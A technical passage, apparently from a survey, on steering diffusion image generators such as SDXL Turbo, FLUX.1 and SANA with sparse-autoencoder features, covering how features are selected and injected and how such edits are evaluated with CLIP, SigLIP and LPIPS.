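Descriptions become unnecessary if the generator can already produce the wanted attribute from a prompt. It makes two pictures from the same starting noise, for example with the prompts "a woman in a red dress" and "a woman in a blue dress". A segmentation network marks the dress in each. For every feature $i$, one then computes the average activation inside the marked area, $s_i^{\text{with}}$ in the red picture and $s_i^{\text{without}}$ in the blue one. Surkov and colleagues, who adapted the score from work on concept removal, rank features by

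$$\gamma_i = \frac{s_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_k s_k^{\text{with}}} - \frac{s_i^{\text{without}}}{\sum_k s_k^{\text{without}}}$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all activation in the area. Using shares prevents a picture with stronger activations overall from raising the score of every feature. With three invented features, the calculation looks like this:

| Feature | Red picture | Share | Blue picture | Share | Score |
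|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 3.0 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.025 | +0.350 |
| blue | 0.0 | 0.000 | 2.8 | 0.350 | −0.350 |
| dress | 5.0 | 0.625 | 5.0 | 0.625 | 0.000 |

The "dress" feature is the most active in both pictures, but the comparison removes it. An edit would add "red" and could also subtract "blue". For most kinds of edit, Surkov and colleagues added the highest-scoring features and subtracted the lowest-scoring ones.

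Because shares always sum to 1, a feature's share can fall even when its activation stays the same. If "red" had an activation of 5.0 in the red picture, the total there would be 10, the share of "dress" would fall to 0.5, and its score would be −0.125. In a dictionary with hundreds of active features, this shift spreads over many of them, but it can still push a harmless feature towards the bottom of the list, where an edit might subtract it.

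Surkov and colleagues averaged the activations over denoising steps and ranked the features of four SDXL Turbo blocks in one list. They could compare features across blocks because every decoder direction has length 1, so equal activations mean equally large contributions. Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from the block that supplies colour and texture, while most of those selected for other edits came from the block for local detail. Few came from the composition block, which surprised the group because those features had strong effects in edits by hand. This may be because two pictures made from the same noise and nearly the same prompt share most of their composition, so the activations of those features hardly differ between them.

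This method's main drawback is that it needs a picture that already shows the wanted change. Someone who has one may need the feature only to apply the change to other pictures or vary its strength. The two pictures in the pair can also differ in ways other than the wanted attribute. If the woman in the red dress stands in brighter light, features for bright fabric will score well too.

Using many pictures reduces such accidents. To find features for ten drawing and painting styles, Xu and colleagues generated each style with eight subjects, such as cats, trees and buildings. They compared a feature's average share in one style with its share in the other nine. A feature for cats does not stand out in this comparison, because cats appear in every style.

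Human labels can replace prompts for finding a feature. Xu and colleagues used labelled images to select one SANA-Sprint feature associated with nudity. They then tested it on 118 other images. In 98% of random pairs of one image with nudity and one without, the feature was more active on the image with nudity (an AUROC of 0.980). This shows that the feature detects nudity, but not that it can be used to add or remove it. *CASL* (2026) takes supervision further by aligning the learned latents themselves with chosen concepts.

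### Searching with a written description

A user may have only the words "red dress", with no feature descriptions or target picture. If the dictionary was trained on CLIP embeddings, the user can compare its decoder directions with the text directly, because CLIP places images and text in the same space. This doesn't work for a DiT, so in D-Scope, Xu and colleagues use each feature's image patches to connect it to the text.

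They generate 10,000 images once and find each feature's most active token in every image. For the 64 images where that activation is highest, they cut out a small patch around the token, four tokens wide and four high. SigLIP 2, a network that, like CLIP, gives images and text comparable vectors, encodes each patch. A weighted average of the 64 vectors then represents the feature:

$$\mathbf{v}_i = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\big(E_V(P_{ij})\big)\Big)$$

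$P_{ij}$ is patch $j$ of feature $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the activation there, $E_V$ is the image encoder, and $\nu$ scales a vector to length 1. The result, $\mathbf{v}_i$, is the feature's visual centroid. It is used only for the search, while the edit uses the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the same index.

Direct retrieval encodes the query $q$ as a text vector $\mathbf{t}(q)$ of length 1 and picks the feature whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to it. For "red dress", this can select a feature for dresses of any colour, since the query names the object as well as the attribute. Contrastive retrieval subtracts a reference query first:

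$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{con}} = \nu\big(\mathbf{t}(\text{red dress}) - \mathbf{t}(\text{dress})\big)$$

In a two-dimensional example, the first axis stands for "dress" and the second for "red", so the vector for "dress" is $(1, 0)$ and the vector for "red dress" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. One feature's patches show dresses in many colours, with centroid $(1, 0)$, and another's show red things, with centroid $(0, 1)$. Direct retrieval gives them scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and picks the dress feature. Subtracting "dress" leaves $(-0.2, 0.6)$, or $(-0.32, 0.95)$ when scaled to length 1, so the dress feature now scores −0.32 and the red feature 0.95. In one of the group's dictionaries, the subtraction removed feature 14976, which mostly represented the object, from the top of the results.

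The reference depends on the source picture's prompt. If the prompt doesn't specify the attribute being changed, the reference is just the object. If the prompt includes a competing attribute, the reference includes it too. To make a rose bloom, for example, Xu and colleagues contrasted "rose in full bloom" with "rose" when the prompt didn't specify the flower's stage, and with "rose bud" when it specified a bud.

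They tested both kinds of retrieval on 1,000 edits covering 100 concepts, using one feature per edit and the best of ten strengths for each. The score is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the description, in thousandths, averaged over 15 dictionaries:

| Generator | Direct retrieval | Contrastive retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 |
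| SANA, the multi-step teacher | 19.8 | 28.4 |

Contrastive retrieval improved the average by 40% or more on the two SANA generators, but by only 11% on Nitro. It did better with all 15 dictionaries on all three generators, though sometimes only slightly. One JumpReLU dictionary rose from 15.2 to 26.8 on SANA-Sprint, while a centred L1 dictionary on Nitro rose from 21.5 to 21.7. Contrastive retrieval did not consistently reduce changes to the rest of the image.

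The test uses SigLIP 2 to choose the feature and the strength and to score the result, so the absolute gains may be overstated. This probably doesn't explain contrastive retrieval's advantage over direct retrieval, because direct retrieval ranks features with the same text vector that the final score uses and still did worse.

Colours, textures and patterns were the easiest to change. Changes of state or shape, such as opening an umbrella, were harder, probably because the method adds the same direction to every token in the region, while opening an umbrella needs different changes in different places. On the SANA generators, contrastive retrieval helped most when the prompt already named a competing attribute.

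Retrieval also depends on having enough patches. A feature enters the search index only if it is active in at least 64 of the 10,000 images. Depending on the dictionary, between 373 and 18,298 of the 18,432 features qualified. A feature for something rare may therefore exist but be impossible to find unless someone generates more images of it. Averaging the patches can also make a feature hard to find. If half of them show red flowers and half show lorries, the centroid lies between the two and may match neither query well.

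### Solving for a small set of features

The methods so far score each feature separately. But an edit such as adding sunglasses may need several features whose directions may overlap, so the five features that score best individually may not be the best group of five. Choosing a group and its coefficients together is a regression problem. The image-editing work that takes this approach uses features of the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors before the DiT starts.

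*SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, which shows why regression might help. It trains an SAE on the output of T5, a text encoder that both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use. To find a direction for laughing, it encodes "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and keeps each feature's highest activation over the words of each prompt. It divides each feature's value for the laughing prompt by the sum of its value for the plain prompt and a small constant, which prevents division by zero. The edit combines the features whose ratio exceeds a set fraction of the largest ratio, weighted by their activations in the laughing prompt.

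A ratio can exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and a feature for laughing rises from 0.5 to 3.0, a ratio of about 5.9. An incidental feature that rises from 0 to 0.2 has a ratio of 20. If the threshold is half the largest ratio, only the incidental feature passes. Kamenetsky and colleagues reduce this risk by having a language model write many prompt pairs for the same edit. They compute a direction for each pair and use singular value decomposition to extract the main direction the pairs share. The researcher still has to choose the threshold.

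*Sparse Relaxed-Lasso Steering*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces such rules with an optimisation. It relies on the fact that an SAE decoder is linear apart from a constant. Raising the feature activations by a list of coefficients $\mathbf{c}$ therefore changes the decoded text vector by exactly $W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{c}$, whatever the prompt. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the wanted change in that vector, the standard Lasso, a regression that favours few nonzero coefficients, minimises

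$$\lVert \mathbf{v} - W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{c}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how far the combined features are from the wanted change. The second adds up the absolute values of the coefficients and pushes small ones to exactly zero. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

The penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Suppose the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the wanted change is 3.0 along "sunglasses", 0.4 along "face" and 0.2 along "hat". With $\lambda = 1$, the Lasso moves each value towards zero by up to 0.5, giving 2.5, 0 and 0. To correct this shrinkage, Sparse Relaxed-Lasso Steering fits the coefficients again using only the chosen features and ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients. With a ridge penalty of 0.05, the coefficient for "sunglasses" rises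 to 2.86. The small ridge penalty is useful when directions overlap, because plain least squares can then give two similar features large coefficients of opposite sign.

The method also chooses the strength automatically, through a search with a fixed number of trials. Across a range of attributes and subjects, including sunglasses and objects "made of stone", it balanced three goals better than competing methods: making the requested change, preserving other content and keeping the image sharp. Because selection and strength both changed, the overall result doesn't show how much the regression contributed. It also doesn't show that the same selection would work on a DiT's image tokens, where the wanted change $\mathbf{v}$ may differ from patch to patch and from step to step.

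The choice of $\mathbf{v}$ matters too, because several directions can produce the same edit. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compares SAEdit's directions for "smile" and "anime" with directions computed from text embeddings without an SAE. Both kinds of direction work, but the cosine similarities between them were close to zero. Two edits are a small sample, but they suggest that a feature can be useful without resembling a direction known to work.

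For language models, *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a regression-like method that approximates the steering objective by a quadratic function and adds features one at a time. For each unused feature $j$, let $e_j$ be the slope of the objective and $q_j$ its curvature, after the coefficients of the features already chosen have adjusted. The best coefficient for feature $j$ is $-e_j/q_j$, and adding the feature lowers the objective by $e_j^2/(2q_j)$. The objective can include a penalty for moving away from ordinary text. An image version could penalise changes that make a picture look unnatural, but it would need a usable approximation of how each feature affects the finished image.

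### Why a matching feature can steer badly

Reading patches, comparing pictures and matching text all select features by their activations, but the edit uses the decoder direction, so a feature's top images may not predict the effect of editing it. In SDXL Turbo's detail block, Surkov and colleagues found that nearly all the features they examined had easily interpretable top images, but strengthening or weakening three of them, including one for pavilions, did not have the expected effect. In the middle block, most features had consistent top images, but changing the features had very subtle effects.

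Language models provide a precedent with many more features. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, about 6,800 in all. To measure what a feature produces, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplified the feature strongly. They then looked at the 20 words that its decoder direction points to most. If $r$ is the rank of the best-placed of these words in the model's prediction, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the rise in

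$$\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

caused by the amplification. It takes a single extra run of the model. In the first half of the layers, features tended to match the words that activated them but had output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. Selecting features by the text that activates them therefore favours early layers, where steering works worst.

About 60% of features had an output score below 0.01, and removing them raised the average number of concept-related words in the steered text by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

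On AxBench, a public benchmark for steering language models, filtering improved scores by less than the headline figure of two to three times. That figure compares the filtered features with scores that the benchmark's creators had published. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The benchmark pairs each concept with a given feature, so filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail, without finding replacement features for them.

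Other work on language models has produced similar results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models for *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* and found only a weak positive association between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well they steered. They propose selecting features by how much amplifying them changes the model's prediction of the next word. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach to steering either. One reason may be feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several features. A dictionary might have separate features for red cloth and red paint, and a search that returns only the top match could miss the one that suits the picture.

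The evidence from DiTs is more encouraging. With every dictionary, the features that Xu and colleagues retrieved by their patches moved the image towards the description on average. Individual features may still fail, and others may work only for certain prompts. For example, the anime feature in FLUX.1 affected a cartoon but not a person.

It therefore makes sense to use activations only to draw up a shortlist, and then to add each candidate to a few pictures with the prompt and noise held fixed. Surkov and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't need a suitable picture. They ran the generator with an empty prompt, switched off all other features in the block, and added the feature being tested at a typical strength. Composition features often produced recognisable objects, and features for colour and texture produced texture-like images. Features from the detail block produced only abstract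 shapes, even though many of them worked well in ordinary pictures. A candidate that fails on an empty prompt may therefore still be useful in a scene where it fits.

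## Applying the feature while the image is generated

Applying a feature takes one ordinary run of the generator, with an extra vector added partway through the network. In their D-Scope benchmark, Xu and colleagues turn a dress red as follows:

1. Generate a source image from a prompt and a fixed sample of starting noise.
2. Mark the dress in this image with a segmentation network, and convert the mask to the grid of image tokens.
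3. Run the generator again with the same prompt, noise and sampling settings.
4. At every denoising step, after the block on which the SAE was trained, add the scaled decoder direction to the tokens inside the mask.
5. Let the remaining blocks and steps run as usual, and convert the finished latent to pixels.

The prompt never asks for red. Since everything else stays the same, any difference between the two pictures comes from the added vector.

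The mask is coarser than the picture. SANA-Sprint represents a 1024×1024 image as a 32×32 grid of tokens, so each token covers 32×32 pixels, and a thin shoulder strap shares its tokens with the skin around it. The mask also keeps the shape of the source object. This works for changing the object's colour, but if the edit is meant to open a closed umbrella, the mask leaves out most of the area the open umbrella would fill.

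### How much to add

The length of the residual stream varies during a run. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that it rises by about a factor of ten over the timesteps. A vector of fixed length could therefore dominate a token at one step and hardly affect it at another. Xu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the added vector against the usual length at each step:

$$\mathbf{h}'_p = \mathbf{h}_p + \rho\,R(t)\,m_p\,\mathbf{u}$$

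Here $\mathbf{h}_p$ is the vector of token $p$ at the current step $t$, and $m_p$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $\rho$ is the steering strength. The reference scale $R(t)$ is the root mean square length of the token vectors at that block and step, measured once on 200 unedited images. So a strength of 0.15 adds a vector 15% as long as a typical token vector.

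Suppose $R(t)$ is 100, the token has length 100 and the direction is at right angles to it. A strength of 0.15 adds a vector of length 15. The token's length grows only to 101.1, but the token turns by $\arctan(0.15)$, or about 8.5 degrees. A strength of 0.30 turns it by about 16.7 degrees and lengthens it to 104.4. At 1.5, the highest strength in the benchmark, the token would turn by 56 degrees, taking it far from the activations the generator normally produces.

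All masked tokens receive the same vector regardless of their length, so longer tokens turn less. At a strength of 0.15, a token of length 50 turns by 16.7 degrees and one of length 200 by 4.3 degrees. Tokens that already point partly in the feature's direction also turn less.

If the SAE was trained on whitened activations, as in FLUX.1, the whitening must be undone before the feature's direction is applied. No correction is needed if all coordinates were scaled by the same factor, because that factor cancels when the direction is scaled to length 1.

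### Adding a feature or rescaling it

Adding a direction works whether or not the feature was active before. The alternative is to multiply an activation that is already there. Surkov and colleagues use both. Their rule for rescaling is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \beta\, z_i\, \mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's current activation at that position. With $\beta = 1$ the feature doubles, and with $\beta = -1$ it disappears. The group also used $\beta = -6$, which goes well past zero and leaves the feature at minus five times its original activation. In their picture of a sloth at a barbecue party, this removed the strings of lights and the umbrellas, and $\beta = 6$ made the corresponding elements more prominent.

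Rescaling needs no mask, because the edit is strongest where the feature is most active and has no effect where the feature is inactive. It therefore cannot introduce anything new. If the "red" feature has an activation of zero on a blue dress, multiplying it by any number still gives zero. Rescaling is mainly useful for exaggerating, weakening or removing something, while adding a feature can bring in an attribute that the picture lacks.

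An obvious way to carry out either edit is to encode the activation, change one number in the code and decode the result. But the decoder returns an imperfect copy of the activation, so this also replaces everything the SAE failed to capture. In the earlier miniature example, the activation $(2,\ 0.7,\ 0.8)$ had the reconstruction $(2,\ 0.636,\ 0.848)$. Doubling "red" and decoding gives $(4,\ 0.636,\ 0.848)$, which changes the other two coordinates as well. The solution is to decode only the difference between the new code $\mathbf{z}'$ and the old code $\mathbf{z}$, and add it to the original activation:

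$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z}) = \underbrace{W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}}_{\text{decoded again}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})}_{\text{what the SAE missed}}$$

This gives $(4,\ 0.7,\ 0.8)$. In SDXL Turbo, the missing part is large enough that leaving it out changes the image even without an edit, so Surkov and colleagues add their feature vectors directly to the activations. Xu and colleagues also keep the missing part when they rescale features to suppress a style.

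### Steering under guidance

Under classifier-free guidance, the effect of an edit depends on whether it goes into the prompted pass, the unprompted pass or both. The guided prediction can be written as a weighted sum of the two passes:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = s\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + (1-s)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$$

Suppose that adding a small vector changes the prompted prediction by $\mathbf{a}_c$ and the unprompted one by $\mathbf{a}_\varnothing$. To first order, the guided prediction then changes by $s\,\mathbf{a}_c + (1-s)\,\mathbf{a}_\varnothing$. If both passes respond in about the same way, so that $\mathbf{a}_c \approx \mathbf{a}_\varnothing \approx \mathbf{a}$, the result depends on where the vector goes:

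| Edit | Change in the guided prediction | With $s=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add in both passes | $\mathbf{a}$ | $1\,\mathbf{a}$ |
| Add in the prompted pass only | $s\,\mathbf{a}$ | $4\,\mathbf{a}$ |
| Add in the prompted pass, subtract in the other | $(2s-1)\,\mathbf{a}$ | $7\,\mathbf{a}$ |

Guidance multiplies the difference between the prompted and unprompted passes by $s$. A vector that shifts both passes equally cancels out of this difference, so guidance amplifies the prompt's influence but not the edit. Subtracting the vector in the unprompted pass, instead of adding it, makes the edit part of the difference, so guidance amplifies the edit along with the prompt.

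Surkov and colleagues saw this in SDXL, a U-Net generator, with a feature for tiger texture. Adding the feature in both passes produced no visible texture, even at twice the strength used for the other versions. Adding it only in the prompted pass worked, and adding it there while subtracting it in the unprompted pass worked best. This is one example, but the order matches the calculation, which gives only $2\,\mathbf{a}$ for doubled strength in both passes at $s=4$.

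Other work uses the same weights. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) learns a separate steering vector for each pass because guidance scales their effects differently. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) adds dense directions, such as one from "not old" to "old", only in the prompted pass.

A steering strength that works at one guidance scale may be wrong at another. When the vector is added in one pass and subtracted in the other, raising $s$ from 4 to 7 increases its effect from 7 to 13 times $\mathbf{a}$. SDXL Turbo in its default setting and FLUX.1 Dev make only one pass per step, so none of this applies to them.

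### Where in the network

In SDXL Turbo, the block in which a feature is added largely determines what kind of change it can make. Surkov and colleagues describe four blocks, listed here in the order in which the network runs them:

| Block | Apparent role | What its features change |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | Whole objects and the setting |
| mid.0 | Unclear, more abstract | Usually very little |
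| up.0.0 | Local detail | Parts such as buttons and collars, if the scene suits them |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | Lighting, colours and surfaces, mostly where added |

Users of SDXL already knew the first and last of these as its "composition" and "style" blocks. To test these roles, the group added features while generating images from an empty prompt, then used CLIP to compare the images with the word "texture". Images made with style-block features scored 0.20 on average, compared with 0.18 for real photographs of textures and 0.16 for images made with composition-block features. The areas that activate a feature were also more uniform in colour for the style block than for the others.

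In the composition block, the images that activate a feature are usually a good guide to what it produces. GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature based on those images. The captions had a CLIP similarity of 0.21 to the activating images, 0.19 to the images that the features produced on an empty prompt, and 0.12 to random images.

Style features seemed to work better when applied to part of an image than to the whole. In one demonstration, the group painted masks onto an image by hand and added several textures one after another, each in its own area, with little change elsewhere.

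These roles are specific to the U-Net. In FLUX.1, most of the evidence on steering comes from layer 18, which two groups use differently. Shabalin and colleagues add the direction to a rectangle of image tokens at the layer where they trained the SAE. Surkov and colleagues add it to the output of layer 18 and of every later layer, which they found gave high-quality results. Because the residual stream carries each added vector forward, by the third of these layers it contains three copies of the vector, plus anything the blocks have computed from it. Strengths from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

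No systematic comparison shows which depth of a DiT is best for steering. Xu and colleagues trained dictionaries at five depths but ran their steering benchmark only at layer 14, in the middle of the network.

### Steering the text instead

One can also leave the image tokens alone and edit the output of the text encoder. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained SAEs on text vectors and let the user describe the change in words, such as "a blue car". If $\mathbf{x}$ holds the text vectors of the prompt and $\mathbf{x}_C$ those of the description, the edited text is

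$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\text{Enc}(\mathbf{x}_C)\big),$$

where $\text{Enc}$ is the SAE's encoder and $\lambda$ is the strength. A negative $\lambda$ moves the image away from the description. Nobody has to search for a feature, because the encoder selects those that the description activates. But it selects all of them, so "a blue car" adds features for cars as well as for blue.

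In SDXL Turbo, this method gradually turned a car blue, and the description "full shot" changed a close-up of a dog into a view of its whole body. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, also a U-Net generator, "minimalist" made a landscape plainer, and a negative strength made it busier. For FLUX.1 Dev, the published examples show only the removal of nudity.

Kim and Ghadiyaram chose the text encoder partly because many generators share the same few encoders, so one SAE can serve several of them. The method also adds little time, raising the time per image on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds. Its main drawback is that it has no mask, so a changed text vector can affect every part of the picture. At higher strengths, the "winter" edit also changed the style of a bench. Kim and Ghadiyaram suggest letting users select a region as future work.

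Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, steered the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with single features. They moved the prompt's vectors towards the feature and the vectors for the unprompted pass away from it, much as Surkov and colleagues did inside SDXL. For 100 pairs of a prompt and an attribute, they measured the CLIP similarity between images and text:

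| Image | Text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Prompt plus attribute | 0.228 |

The steered images' similarity to the prompt was 0.012 higher when the prompt included the attribute, which suggests that the features added what they should. But the images' similarity to the original prompt fell by 0.048, four times as much, so the edits evidently changed a good deal else. The table doesn't compare the original images with the longer prompt, which would show how much of the 0.012 gain came from steering.

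Olson and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5, a DiT, much harder to steer. It combines three text encoders, and many features in an SAE trained on their joint output had no clear meaning. Steering that works with one text encoder may therefore not work in generators that use several.

In a DiT like FLUX.1, a third option, between the two sites, is to edit the text tokens as they pass through the blocks alongside the image tokens. *SHIFT* (2026) does this with dense directions. It takes pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", averages the difference between their text tokens after a block, and adds that average during generation. The same edit should be possible with sparse features, but it would need a dictionary trained on text tokens, and the FLUX.1 dictionaries described so far cover only image tokens.

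### When in the run

In a run with many steps, the same edit can have quite different effects depending on when it is applied. The most detailed evidence comes from *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, which trained separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of the run in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It then edited the middle block of the U-Net during the early ($t$ from 1.0 to 0.6), middle (0.6 to 0.2) or final (0.2 to 0) period.

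Their content edits are meant to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they strengthen the apple features in the bottom-right quarter and suppress them everywhere else, and the apples then appear in that quarter. They tested the method with a bee, a book and a dog in all four quarters. It worked when applied early in the run, but in the middle period it distorted the picture without moving the objects. In one case, strengthening "book" at the top left turned a teacup there into a book, while the large book in the scene stayed where it was. Edits in the final period changed only small details.

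Style edits behaved differently. Adding a feature active on cartoons across the whole picture in the early period rearranged the scene but did not make it look like a cartoon at any strength. In the middle period, the same kind of edit produced a cartoon look while leaving the objects in place, and increasing the strength made the look more pronounced. In the final period, it changed only minor textures. Features for paintings and for beaches showed the same pattern.

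These results fit what the group found in the activations. At the first step, when the network's output still shows nothing recognisable, the group could already use the active features to predict roughly where objects would be. The predicted areas overlapped the final ones with a score of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. The score had levelled off by the middle of the run, at about the point where edits stopped moving objects.

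The early edits needed a large strength. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information bypasses the edit through the unprompted pass and through the U-Net's skip connections, which directly link its shrinking and enlarging paths. The skip connections seem the more likely cause because, according to the first-order calculation above, leaving the unprompted pass unedited amplifies an edit to the prompted one. A DiT without skip connections should have less of this leakage.

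Surkov and colleagues started the edit at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 of a 25-step SDXL run. The later they started, the more of the original picture survived. Features from the style block also began to take effect later in the run than those from the composition block. In few-step SDXL Turbo, the same order from composition to style appears across the blocks within a single step. Someone using a one-step generator can therefore choose which block to edit, but has no choice of step.

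There is much less evidence on timing for DiTs. Shabalin and colleagues steered FLUX.1 in only the first five of seven steps, because steering in all seven left visible artefacts. The late steps may be the problem, since they mostly refine texture and leave little chance to correct a disturbance. But steering in seven steps also adds more of the direction in total than steering in five. Comparing different sets of five steps, or lowering the strength when using all seven, would help separate these explanations. Xu and colleagues steered at every step in multi-step SANA and still moved the edited region towards the description on average.

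Yeung and colleagues tested whether the direction itself should change from step to step, using 296 pairs of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared two sets of dictionaries trained separately for each of six steps with a single dictionary trained only on the first step and reused throughout. For the same amount of change to the image, the reused dictionary moved pictures towards the new prompt by 0.135 on their measure, while the two sets moved them by 0.099 and 0.163. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, so step-specific directions showed no clear gain. *SHIFT* also computes its direction at the first step and reuses it for the rest of the run.

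For a multi-step generator, a reasonable first attempt is to start edits that move or add objects at the first step, and edits to style or surface somewhat later. Finding the exact steps takes trial and error, particularly in a DiT.

### Why a feature works under one prompt and not another

The anime feature in FLUX.1 is the clearest case where steering depends on the prompt. It worked on "A cartoon" but not on "A person". The same decoder direction was added in both cases, but to different activations.

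The blocks after the edit are nonlinear, so their response to a vector depends on what else the token contains. To first order, a small added vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ changes the output by

$$\Delta \approx J(\mathbf{h})\,\boldsymbol{\delta},$$

where the matrix $J(\mathbf{h})$ describes how sensitive the rest of the network is to small changes around the activations $\mathbf{h}$. For a cartoon, later blocks may still be settling what kind of cartoon to draw, and a push towards anime can tip the result. For a photographic person they may hardly use that direction at all. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that each image has its own local set of features and that steering may work only within it.

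SDXL Turbo shows a similar pattern. Surkov and colleagues found that features in the detail block edit well as long as the surroundings are relevant. They think these features often need matching features in other blocks. Features in the composition block, which runs earlier, depend less on context.

Suppression also depends on the prompt. In FLUX.1, subtracting a feature removed only small details and required much more complex prompts than adding one.

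A feature can work against the prompt, even though its effect depends on the prompt. In half of the 1,000 edits by Xu and colleagues, the prompt names a competing attribute, such as a green dress when the aim is a red one. Changing a dress's colour leaves it a dress, so the edit requires less change from the later blocks than turning a photograph into a drawing. When a feature has no effect, it is worth naming the broad category in the prompt, such as "a cartoon", and using the feature to choose the particular kind. If the prompt can't change, the remaining options are to use a feature from an earlier block or edit the text vectors.

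## Measuring control, and how single features compare with prompts and dense directions

A striking picture can show that a feature had an effect once, but not how often the feature works or whether a reworded prompt would have done better. Answering those questions requires scores averaged over many edits. Every score in common use misses some things, which affects how to read the results.

### Measuring the requested change

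The most common measure is the similarity between a picture and a description of what it should show. CLIP and SigLIP turn an image $I$ and a text $q$ into vectors $E_V(I)$ and $E_T(q)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S(I,q)=\frac{E_V(I)\cdot E_T(q)}{\lVert E_V(I)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(q)\rVert}$$

These scores fall within a narrow range. In Surkov and colleagues' caption test of SDXL Turbo features, random images scored 0.12, and images generated from the caption itself, which they treat as an upper bound, scored only 0.25. A rise of a few hundredths can therefore reflect a visible change.

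The raw score also depends on what was in the picture before the edit. A blue dress already matches "red dress" fairly well, because it is a dress. Benchmarks therefore subtract the score of the unedited picture. Xu and colleagues also restrict the comparison to the object, which gives the target gain

$$\Delta = S\big(C(I),q\big)-S\big(C(I^{(0)}),q\big).$$

Here $I$ is the steered picture, $I^{(0)}$ is the unedited one, and $C$ crops both to the same rectangle around the object, with a margin of 15% on each side. A red glow on the wall just behind the dress therefore counts, but red curtains elsewhere in the room don't.

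A high similarity means that the encoder associates the picture with the words, and an exaggerated picture can score higher than a natural one. For example, images from SDXL Turbo's style features scored higher than real photographs on the word "texture". Small defects can also go undetected because the encoder shrinks images before processing them. The SigLIP 2 version behind D-Scope's feature index takes images of 384×384 pixels, while the generators produce 1024×1024, so a defect such as a mangled button may be invisible at the smaller size.

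Directional CLIP compares two changes instead of a picture and a text. If $q_0$ describes the unedited picture, the score is

$$\cos\big(E_V(I)-E_V(I^{(0)}),\ E_T(q)-E_T(q_0)\big).$$

The score is high when the picture has moved in the same direction as the description. If the edit also changes the lighting, the image vector moves in a direction that the text difference lacks, and the score falls. Because the score is a cosine, it ignores how far the image vector moves. Suppose the text difference points along $(1,0)$. An edit that moves the image vector by $(0.02,\ 0.01)$ scores 0.89, while one that moves it by $(0.20,\ 0.15)$ scores 0.80, although it went ten times as far in the requested direction. An edit meant to turn a dress red can therefore score higher if it only turns the dress faintly pink. None of the three image benchmarks discussed below reports this measure.

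### Measuring everything else

LPIPS, the perceptual distance between two pictures, passes both through a pretrained image network such as AlexNet and compares the activations at each position:

$$\text{LPIPS}(I,I^{(0)})=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{p}\big\lVert \mathbf{w}_\ell\odot(\mathbf{y}_{\ell p}-\mathbf{y}^{(0)}_{\ell p})\big\rVert^2$$

The vectors $\mathbf{y}_{\ell p}$ and $\mathbf{y}^{(0)}_{\ell p}$ are the activations of layer $\ell$ at position $p$ for the two pictures, scaled to length 1, and $N_\ell$ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights $\mathbf{w}_\ell$ come from human judgements of which pictures look alike.

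LPIPS doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so an edit that does nothing gets the best possible score, 0. Turning a dress red raises the score, and raises it more if the dress is large. Moving a tree slightly to the left also raises it, although a viewer might not notice.

Measuring LPIPS only outside the object's mask excludes most of the requested change from the score. Xu and colleagues widen the mask by 12 pixels and average the distance over the rest of the picture. This works well for a change of colour. But when a closed umbrella opens, most of the new canopy lies outside the old outline and counts as damage. The measure also misses real damage inside the outline, such as melted fabric. Averaging hides small but serious faults too. For example, a ruined face that covers 2% of the background, with a distance of 0.5 there, adds only 0.01 to the score.

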